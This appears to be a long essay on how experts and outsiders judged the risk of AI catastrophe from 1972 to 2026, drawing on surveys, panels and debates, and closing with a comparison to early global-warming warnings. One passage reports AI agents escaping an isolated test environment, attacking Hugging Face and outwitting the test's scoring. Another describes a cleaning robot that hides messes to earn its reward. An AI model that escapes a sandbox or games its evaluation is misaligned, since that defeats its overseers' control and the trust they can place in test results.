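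The idea of a machine takeover had occurred to specialists by 1972, and many of them didn't dismiss it. Oddly, little research followed. If nearly half of a group of engineers thought a type of bridge had a substantial risk of collapse, someone would normally be paid to investigate. Perhaps the computer scientists thought the danger too distant to study, or perhaps they answered the questionnaire without much thought.

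### Who worked on the question from 2000 to 2014

Three organizations did most of the work on AI catastrophe after 2000. Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky soon came to think such AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to preventing a disaster. It became MIRI in 2013. Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study AI along with other threats to humanity. In 2012 Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

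They had very little money. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and the Oxford institute did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014 and together spent $1.75 million on it, so the Cambridge center can't yet have added much. At $100,000 to $150,000 a person, including overheads, that would have paid for about 12 to 18 people. That year, one division of the US National Science Foundation spent $184.87 million, more than a hundred times as much, on research into information and intelligent systems, according to figures AI Impacts collected separately.

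The $1.75 million covers only organizations that set out to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines. It excludes mainstream computer scientists who worked on proving that programs behave as intended. Some of their results might have helped to control advanced AI, but they weren't asking whether AI would cause a catastrophe. *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016) reports that Yudkowsky complained in 2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on the question. He was exaggerating slightly, since the Oxford institute accounted for about half of the effort.

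With so few people working on the question, there was little room for criticism. The Oxford group worked mostly on broad strategy and MIRI on a fairly narrow set of technical problems, so neither had many colleagues equipped to find its mistakes. One detailed criticism of the Singularity Institute came in 2012 from Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that people might build advanced AI as a tool that answers questions and has no goals of its own. In an established field, rival researchers would do this kind of criticism.

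### The AAAI panel

The main scientific society for AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), did consider the question. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel to study the field's long-term future, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, among them Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman. Nearly all were prominent computer scientists, such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz, and none came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

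The AAAI panel split into three groups, which covered the pace and control of AI, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 members met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group on pace and control suggested reassuring the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

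However, the panelists thought more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion better and to learn how likely one was. That is an unusual request from people who had already found the likelihood low, and it suggests they thought the arguments on both sides were still rough.

Horvitz and Selman's five-page summary, which they called an interim report, gives the panel's conclusion about loss of control but not the reasoning behind it. They supplied the same report when a book on the singularity reprinted the panel's findings in 2012. Six members also presented highlights in a one-hour session at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, in July 2009. An outsider could therefore easily find out that the panel was skeptical, but not whether it had found a flaw in Good's argument.

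The panel was probably skeptical partly because AI was progressing slowly. Horvitz and Selman contrasted their meeting with the one that molecular biologists had held at Asilomar in 1975, when new methods of altering genes seemed to need urgent attention. AI researchers openly described their own field's progress as somewhat disappointing. Selman later recalled, in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Opinions that depend so heavily on the current rate of progress are of little use in predicting what would happen if progress sped up.

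The panel's skepticism is still some evidence. Suppose panels like this one would be skeptical 95 percent of the time if there was no danger and 70 percent if there was a danger several decades away. Someone who gave the danger a 20 percent chance should then have lowered it to about 16 percent. A much larger change might have been right if the panel had published a specific flaw that others could check.

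### Chalmers and his critics

The best public argument of the period took place in a philosophy journal. Chalmers thought academics had resisted the idea of an intelligence explosion, perhaps because it seemed speculative. He listed a few exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organized symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. The journal *Futures* had also published a debate, in which Bostrom answered five commentators on his claim that machines might well outsmart people within 50 years. His reply was titled *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*.

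Chalmers set the argument out in steps so that critics would have to say which one they rejected:

1. People will build AI as intelligent as they are, within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

Each step assumes no obstacle such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He listed the end of the human race among the possible results, along with cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty.

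The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published 26 responses. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted nine philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors, with others from fields including economics, physics and neuroscience. By his rough count, four were wholeheartedly convinced that an intelligence explosion was likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly skeptical and seven rejected the idea outright. Six of the eight AI researchers were convinced or sympathetic, almost the reverse of the AAAI panel's verdict. But the responses are no better as a poll. The guest editor, Uziel Awret, explains in his *Introduction* (2012) that he solicited commentaries, and people who find a subject silly rarely agree to write about it.

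The objections matter more than the count. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of improvements can go on forever without the total passing a fixed limit. If the first generation of AI gains 1 unit of intelligence and each later generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 2. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as a gain of at least some fixed size, which rules out such a series. But McDermott can still doubt that each generation will be able to take another step of that size. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, similarly suggested that extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines. Thorstad later made diminishing returns central to his own case against an intelligence explosion.

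Chalmers thought only three of the seven outright skeptics had engaged with his arguments in detail. He was judging his own critics, so his count is not impartial, but the exchange at least produced objections and answers that a reader could compare.

It produced much less about danger. About twelve of the contributors wrote mainly about whether human-level AI or an intelligence explosion would happen, and only three wrote mainly about how to handle one. The others discussed topics like consciousness and whether a person could survive as a computer program. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved more attention, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about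 it. Judging by the spending figures for 2014, probably fewer than twenty people were doing so that year.

Many philosophers remained unimpressed. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compared the idea to an urban legend because it combines some scientific plausibility with an ending that makes people shudder. That may explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the idea is false, since true warnings can also be frightening.

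### Economics, machine ethics and a textbook

Hanson was the economist who had studied the subject most. Awret reports that Hanson accepted all three of Chalmers's premises but thought the case for human-level AI rested more on long-run trends in economic growth than on Good's argument. Hanson also thought the abilities of whole societies mattered more than the intelligence of any single machine. On that view, no one system is likely to get far ahead of everyone else, and people might protect themselves through contracts that AI systems would be legally bound to honor. He had debated this at length with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. His criticism was serious and came from an adjacent field, but he was one professor, and few other economists joined the debate.

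Machine ethics was a small academic field that studied how to build machines able to make moral decisions. It had its own symposium by 2005 and several books by 2011. Its researchers mostly asked how software or robots should behave in fairly ordinary situations, such as caring for the elderly, rather than whether people would lose control of machines smarter than them. They did follow the larger debate. For example, Wallach and Allen (2009) listed the panel's members in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a post on their blog about artificial moral agents. Machine ethics could therefore have been an adjacent field for AI catastrophe, but it contributed little to the question before 2015.

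Students of AI could read about the danger in their main textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The third edition, which appeared around the time of the panel, has a section on the ethics and risks of AI. The last risk it lists is that the field's success might mean the end of the human race. Russell and Norvig discuss how a system might misjudge its surroundings, develop unintended behavior as it learns, or pursue a badly chosen goal. For example, a machine told to minimize human suffering might conclude that the surest way was to eliminate humans. They also cite Yudkowsky's work on designing friendly AI. The discussion takes up only a few pages of more than a thousand, but it shows that two leading specialists thought the idea respectable enough to teach.

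### What researchers said when somebody asked

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents estimated the year by which such a system would have an even chance of existing. They also assigned probabilities to five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, if one were built.

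| Group | Replies | Even chance by (median) | On balance bad (mean) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
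| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom reported that experts saw a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure depends heavily on who replied. Two-thirds of the responses came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. Some were committed to building general AI, and some had come to a meeting about its risks. The most-cited authors, who better represent the field's leaders, put the same chance at 21 percent.

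Even among those authors, 71 of 100 didn't reply, and people who thought the subject foolish may have been the least likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen people who hadn't responded, but only three then replied. We can safely set only a lower limit of about 2.3 percent, which is what the average for all hundred would have been if every missing author had put the chance of existential catastrophe at zero.

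The figures for catastrophe are also means, so a few extreme answers can raise them. If two of the 29 people were certain of catastrophe, their answers would account for nearly all of the 8 percent, even if everyone else thought it almost impossible.

Respondents rated their expertise on these questions at 5.85 on a scale from 0 to 9, slightly below the 6.26 they gave themselves for technical work on AI, though they had a track record only in the technical work.

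### An unowned question or a rejected one

People can read this history in two ways. On one reading, AI catastrophe was an unowned question on which scattered individuals had commented. On the other, specialists looked at it and mostly found it remote, so that an outsider who took it seriously was rejecting expert opinion. The four tests help to decide between them:

| | Studied for a living | Criticism by shared methods | Gain from being right | Reached outsiders |
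|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, Wiener and Good | No | No | No | Partly |
| The three institutes | Yes, by fewer than 20 people | Barely | No, donors already shared the worry | Partly |
| AAAI panel | No | In private, for some months | No | Yes, without its reasons |
| Chalmers and his critics | No | Yes, in one exchange | No | Yes |
| Hanson's economics | As part of his work | Partly | Weakly | Yes |
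| Machine ethics | Yes, but on nearer problems | Yes, on those problems | Weakly | Yes |
| Russell and Norvig's textbook | No | No | No | Yes |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | No | No | No | Yes |

The third column is the strongest evidence against the idea that the question had an expert community. A panelist who wrongly reassured the public in 2009 would lose nothing for decades, and a MIRI researcher who wrongly alarmed the public would keep his donors. The fourth column helps an outsider least, because the value of a published opinion depends on the work behind it.

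The second reading fits the question of timing best. AI researchers knew how their programs worked and why earlier hopes had failed, so they had good reason to doubt that human-level machines were close. But they had no settled view. In 2006, about four-fifths of the votes at the anniversary conference were for more than 50 years or never. Six or seven years later, half of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom saw an even chance of human-level machines by 2050. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since doing most jobs is easier than simulating every aspect of human intelligence, but an expert consensus that shifts this much with the question is weak.

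The first reading is closer to the truth about the danger itself. Expecting machines to remain limited for 50 years is different from expecting people to control them afterward. The panel's brief report is the only collective judgment on control from the period. Russell and Norvig's textbook and the most-cited authors' answers suggest some leading researchers were less comfortable than the panel.

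Some experts had therefore considered AI catastrophe by 2014, but fewer than twenty people studied it for a living, and the experts who dismissed it had seldom published their reasons. An outsider had enough reason to investigate the question himself, but not enough to be confident of his answer.

### What changed from 2014 to 2016

The subject became respectable quickly. In May 2014 Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek asked in a newspaper article whether people were taking AI seriously enough. In *Superintelligence*, published that summer, Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue almost any goal and would be very hard to control. The book sold well and drew responses from many people who had never read the earlier papers.

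In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tegmark and Tallinn had helped found, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for academics, company researchers and people from the older institutes. An open letter followed, calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Horvitz, Selman and Tom Dietterich, who had all sat on the AAAI panel. Their signatures show that they wanted more research, as the panel had, but not that they had come to expect a catastrophe. The letter mentions avoiding potential pitfalls but not extinction. Horvitz had also started a study of AI's effects, meant to last a hundred years, and he traced it back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014).

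The entrepreneur Elon Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and in the summer of 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. AI Impacts estimates that spending on AI safety rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had some program in the area. Part of the increase came from higher salaries, because several researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to companies that paid far more. There were still few specialists. At the end of 2016, MIRI was the largest technical group, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers.

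According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus of its grants in 2016, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened the same year. Russell led the center, which was based at the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which discussed accidents in ordinary machine learning through the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depends on seeing no mess. Researchers could reproduce faults like these in small experiments and test each other's remedies, so the new field began to meet the criterion of shared methods.

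Most of the new funding was for making AI safer, and researchers could accept it without estimating how likely a catastrophe was. Someone who found a way to stop a cleaning robot from hiding messes could publish a paper on it whether or not advanced AI was going to threaten humanity.

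## What specialists concluded once AI safety became a field

AI Impacts surveyed the wider field of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking how likely an AI catastrophe was. Katja Grace, who led these four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underestimated how sound the survey's method is. The surveys give some idea of whether experts agreed with the outsiders who had raised the alarm.

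### Four surveys of AI researchers

For the first two rounds of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all the questions were identical in both rounds. The fourth round covered six conferences and journals. AI Impacts conducted it in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results.

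| Round | Researchers | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people (median) | Probability of the worst outcome (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (extremely bad effect) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% (extremely bad effect) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% (on either question) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) |

In one question, researchers divide 100 percent among five long-run effects of such machines, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)." According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the median researcher in 2016 gave the worst effect 5 percent and the best 20 percent. The median for the worst effect was also 5 percent in 2022, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), and in 2023, when the mean was 9 percent, according to *AI Impacts 2023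 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

Moderate worry seems to have been common before AI safety was a field, though few people had asked about it. The most-cited AI authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent, almost the same as the mean ten years later. The samples differ, but these figures suggest that researchers did not gradually adopt the outsiders' fears.

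AI Impacts also asks directly for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was again 5 percent, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2 percent, nearly twice the mean for an extremely bad effect. The direct question is broader because it mentions loss of power, and people dividing 100 percent among five effects may leave less for the last one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round, lists two other versions of the question, one limited to the next hundred years and one about people's inability to control AI.

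In 2023, a majority of researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance to extinction or something as severe (TIME, 2024). The share giving at least 10 percent depended on the wording of the question. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports 38 percent for the question that listed five effects and 41 to 51 percent for the versions that asked directly. In 2024, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent across the three direct versions, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

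Most of the people invited did not reply. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, puts the response rate at 21 percent in 2016 and 17 percent in 2022. It fell to 10 percent in 2024. In the extreme case where everyone who ignored the last invitation would have given an estimate below 10 percent, the share giving at least 10 percent would drop from 51 percent to about 4 percent, or some 760 researchers. AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few people from leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

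Support for safety research is clearer than any estimate of the risk. In 2016, 48 percent of researchers wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI and 12 percent wanted less. In 2024, 72 percent wanted more safety research. Researchers disagreed about slowing AI down, with 34 percent preferring faster progress, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current rate. More of them were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes (83 percent) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46 percent). Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. A person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still have a different main concern, but the 3 percent is a useful check on headlines about frightened scientists.

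### How much thought lies behind the numbers

In 2016 Grace also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question as when they could do every task. The median answer was 2138 for occupations and 2061 for tasks. In 2024 the two answers were still 56 years apart. Alexander suggests that many respondents had worked on vision programs or car-assembly robots and had never thought about the future of AI in these terms. People without a settled opinion make one up on the spot, and a small change in wording can then change it a lot.

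Their forecasts of specific achievements support this suspicion. The 2016 group predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and by Alexander's count it was too early on six and too late on six. The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came sooner than its median forecast, and it had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of coming that soon. It expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019. People who build AI systems therefore seem to have no special skill at predicting what AI will do next. The 2022 group's mistakes all came from expecting too little of AI, so they give no reason to think the researchers are exaggerating.

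The figure of 5 percent may be a guess made on the spot. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for when machines will be able to do every task 14 years earlier, which leaves less time to make such machines safe, but their median probability for the worst outcome stayed at 5 percent. Better safety research might have made up for the lost time, or 5 percent may just be the number people choose for something unlikely that they don't want to dismiss.

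In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety and their views on existential risk from AI. He found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to basic concepts of AI safety. According to the summary of his results in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), differences in exposure partly explain why experts disagree about the risk. He also found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

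If the unworried experts simply haven't heard the arguments, their low estimates are weak evidence against the danger. But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the subject silly soon stop reading. A single survey can't show whether reading changes experts' estimates or their existing views affect how much they read. To find out, researchers could ask a random half of a group of AI experts to spend a week reading the best writers on both sides, then compare the two halves' estimates.

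### What specialists said in 2026

By 2026 many people studied the risks of AI for a living. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, 269 of whom had worked professionally on AI risk for at least two years. About 45 percent of those who gave an employer worked at universities and 4 percent at leading AI companies. The study appears to be the source for NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, which reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without more safeguards. The experts counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a single cyberattack could cost enough to qualify without threatening humanity.

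The subject also has an academic literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, cites AI Impacts' survey as well as journal articles on human extinction, including one in *Philosophy & Technology* about AI.

The most alarming statements came from people inside the AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction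 warning*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at no less than 10 percent and called that figure "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

These people are all worried, but they disagree widely about the odds. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent but didn't specify a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. A 10 percent chance over ten years works out to about 1 percent a year, and a 70 percent chance over three years to about 33 percent a year.

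At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks the risk is effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his estimate as below 0.01 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such numbers, and Hinton partly agrees. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it." He concludes that people should be cautious, while Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't restrict anyone based on a guess.

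Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 2024 survey gives outsiders little to defer to. A quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair description of the probability estimates, but it goes too far, because about three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1 percent, which is enough to justify precautions. AI safety now has an expert community for questions such as how to detect a system that cheats on its tests. But there is still no shared method for estimating the probability of catastrophe, and nobody gains by estimating it correctly.

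### What the early writers got right and wrong

The outsiders were right that the subject deserved research, as most AI researchers now say. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them and to outwit it. Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines that win on points in ways their owners don't want. The attack supports the claim that capable systems can pursue a badly specified goal by harmful means. The attack is much weaker evidence that such systems could take permanent control, because Hugging Face noticed it and people stopped it.

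Early writers were less successful at predicting how people would build AI. Wei Dai, who had argued with Yudkowsky for years on the same forum, lists several of Yudkowsky's errors in a comment on an essay there, *The problem of graceful deference*. Dai says Yudkowsky thought a small team could win the race to advanced AI while also making it safe, and expected faster progress than he got on problems he chose himself, such as decision theory. Large companies took the lead instead, and they trained enormous neural networks whose reasoning nobody designed. Yudkowsky now uses that fact in his own argument, saying in his book with Nate Soares that engineers grow these systems and can't inspect their plans.

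Someone who is wrong about how a machine will be built can still be right that it will be dangerous, because the argument about badly chosen goals applies to many designs. But the mistakes are a reason to distrust the details of early scenarios, and anyone who was very sure of them was overconfident. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion remains unsettled. Klainerman mentions systems that propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but he notes that this doesn't yet show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

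### Whether the worried chose their own experts

People who feared AI founded the first institutes, paid for many of the early grants and recruited students who shared their concern. A critic can say that the specialists agree with the outsiders because the outsiders picked them. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers are very worried about catastrophe. If one in ten of the worried goes into safety work and one in 200 of the rest does, the field will have 100 very worried members and 45 others. That is about 69 percent very worried, compared with 10 percent of all researchers, and it would happen whether or not AI was dangerous.

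The effect is large in practice. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, people answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey before the speakers began. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent for AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to come, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023. The interviews in which Irving and Nanda gave their estimates have a similar problem. The nonprofit Palisade Research found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that safety staff are overrepresented among them.

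This objection applies less to AI Impacts' surveys, which start from lists of published authors. Those researchers gave a median of 10 percent in 2024, well below what many safety staff say, so selection probably explains some of the difference. Selection can also lower the estimates, because people who think AI will kill everyone may refuse to build it. Those who stay have careers, and often shares, that depend on its success. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

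Even honest specialists may repeat one another. In *The problem of graceful deference*, the essayist says he was working on decision theory in 2016 mainly because Yudkowsky was, and he wishes he had told people so. He thinks so many people followed Yudkowsky's judgment that the whole group put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build advanced AI. He also suspects that the common belief that such AI is less than ten years away is less of a consensus than it looks. He proposes that people say when they are deferring and to whom, so that critics can examine the original opinion. Wei Dai thought that people who were giving their careers to the subject could have studied its main questions and formed their own views.

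Researchers who changed their minds are better evidence, because nobody recruited them for being worried about AI. Hinton and Bengio are known for developing deep learning, the method behind current AI. Bengio has said that he and others expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and that it might now take only a few years. Suppose leading researchers with no earlier interest in the danger would become alarmed half the time if it was serious and a fifth of the time if it wasn't. If two of them become alarmed and a third, like LeCun, doesn't, a person who gave a serious danger a 20 percent chance should raise that to about 49 percent.

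That assumes the three judged independently. They have known one another's work for decades and all watched the same systems improve, so the real increase should be smaller. Bengio's explanation is also mostly about speed. Rapid progress shows that dangerous AI could come sooner, leaving less time to prepare, but it doesn't show that people will fail to control it. On that point, he and Hinton have little more evidence than LeCun does.

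### What one case can prove

In 2017, while defending modesty, Lewis counted AI as the "one big win" of the rationalist community, the people around Yudkowsky and LessWrong who try to improve their own reasoning. He saw little else in the community's favor. In his experience, its answers didn't impress specialists in subjects such as animal consciousness and quantum mechanics, even when they agreed with its conclusions. Another participant said this didn't match his conversations with physicists. Lewis added that single cases prove little, because neither modest people nor their critics expect to be right every time.

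How much one correct claim shows about people's judgment depends on how many unusual claims they made. Suppose 20 percent of the unusual claims made by someone with good judgment are right, compared with 5 percent for someone with ordinary judgment. The person with good judgment is about 3.4 times as likely to get exactly one of two claims right, but the person with ordinary judgment is about 6.5 times as likely to get exactly one of twenty right. There is no agreed list of the rationalists' unusual claims, so their supporters and critics can each cite the AI case and reach opposite conclusions.

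It is also unclear how strongly the AI case counts against deferring to experts. Someone who followed ordinary AI researchers in 2016 would have put the probability of extinction-level outcomes at about 5 percent and supported more safety research, since four times as many researchers wanted more as wanted less. The outsiders' advantage was that they started work about fifteen years before that survey. Yudkowsky believes that superhuman AI built by present methods would kill everyone. Most specialists still put the probability far lower, and it is not yet known who is right.

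The early warnings about AI disprove the rule that a warning is never worth investigating unless an expert community backs it. But a single success doesn't show how often such warnings deserve attention, because that depends on how many others people raised and how those turned out.

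## Catastrophic risks that outsiders raised before any field owned them

Scientists have had decades to examine several warnings that came from outside the field best placed to judge them, including warnings about global warming, asteroid impacts, the ozone layer and the climate after a nuclear war. These four differ in who raised them, whether an expert community owned the question, what adjacent fields said, how long acceptance took and what settled the matter. Researchers now accept the first three but still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

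### Callendar and carbon dioxide

Guy Stewart Callendar was a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, and that three quarters of it was still there. He calculated that the gas was warming the world by 0.003°C a year. Weather records showed a rise of about 0.005°C a year, so carbon dioxide could account for roughly 60 percent of the warming. He expected a doubling of the gas to raise temperatures by 2°C.

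The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had already calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. But most experts thought a laboratory test had refuted him, according to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics. Knut Ångström, another Swedish scientist, had an assistant send infrared radiation, the kind that carries heat away from the ground, through a tube of carbon dioxide. When the assistant removed a third of the gas, almost the same amount of radiation got through. Ångström concluded that the carbon dioxide already in the air blocked all the radiation that the gas could block. Water vapor also seemed to block the same wavelengths.

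Ångström mistakenly treated the atmosphere as a single slab. Earth loses heat to space from the thin upper air, where radiation can escape. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which this radiation escapes. The air there is colder and gives off less heat, so the planet warms until outgoing heat again matches incoming heat. Arrhenius had made a similar point in reply, but few people noticed. In 1931 the physicist E. O. Hulburt published calculations that supported Arrhenius, in a journal few meteorologists read.

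Meteorologists therefore owned part of the question and had settled on a wrong answer. A few physicists had the correction, but nobody had the job of connecting their work to the meteorologists'. The historian Spencer Weart finds in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* that people learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than half a century after 1896.

Callendar himself got a cool reception. Perkowitz (2021), in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change*, reports that Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence" and thought a non-expert couldn't understand the physics. Other objections were better. Old measurements of the gas were unreliable, since a nearby factory or even a flock of sheep could change them. The oceans held about fifty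 times as much carbon as the air and might absorb the surplus. Callendar had also left out clouds and the heat that rising air carries upward. AIP concludes that the scientists who dismissed him were "reasoning well enough."

They were also right to doubt that Callendar had already detected human-caused warming. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared his temperature record, based on only 147 weather stations, with a modern one and found a close match (a correlation of 0.81). But most of the rise he had found was probably natural. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, dated the point when human influence exceeded natural variation to the 1970s. A reader in 1938 had good reason to investigate Callendar's claim but not to be confident of it. Callendar was not warning of danger either, since he thought the extra warmth would help farmers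 and keep the glaciers away.

Most of the missing evidence came from research with other purposes. In the 1940s and 1950s the American military paid for better infrared measurements, which interested weapons engineers. The measurements showed that carbon dioxide and water vapor block slightly different wavelengths, with gaps between them. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used a computer to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by 3 to 4°C. The oceanographer Roger Revelle then worked out that seawater's chemistry let the ocean's surface take up only about a tenth as much extra gas as a simple calculation suggested. In 1960 Charles David Keeling reported that carbon dioxide in the air was rising, based on two years of careful measurements in Antarctica.

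Even so, leading climatologists still had doubts in 1970. The world's climate scientists did not announce that they had clearly detected the warming until 2001, 63 years after Callendar's paper. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is now 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

### Asteroid impacts

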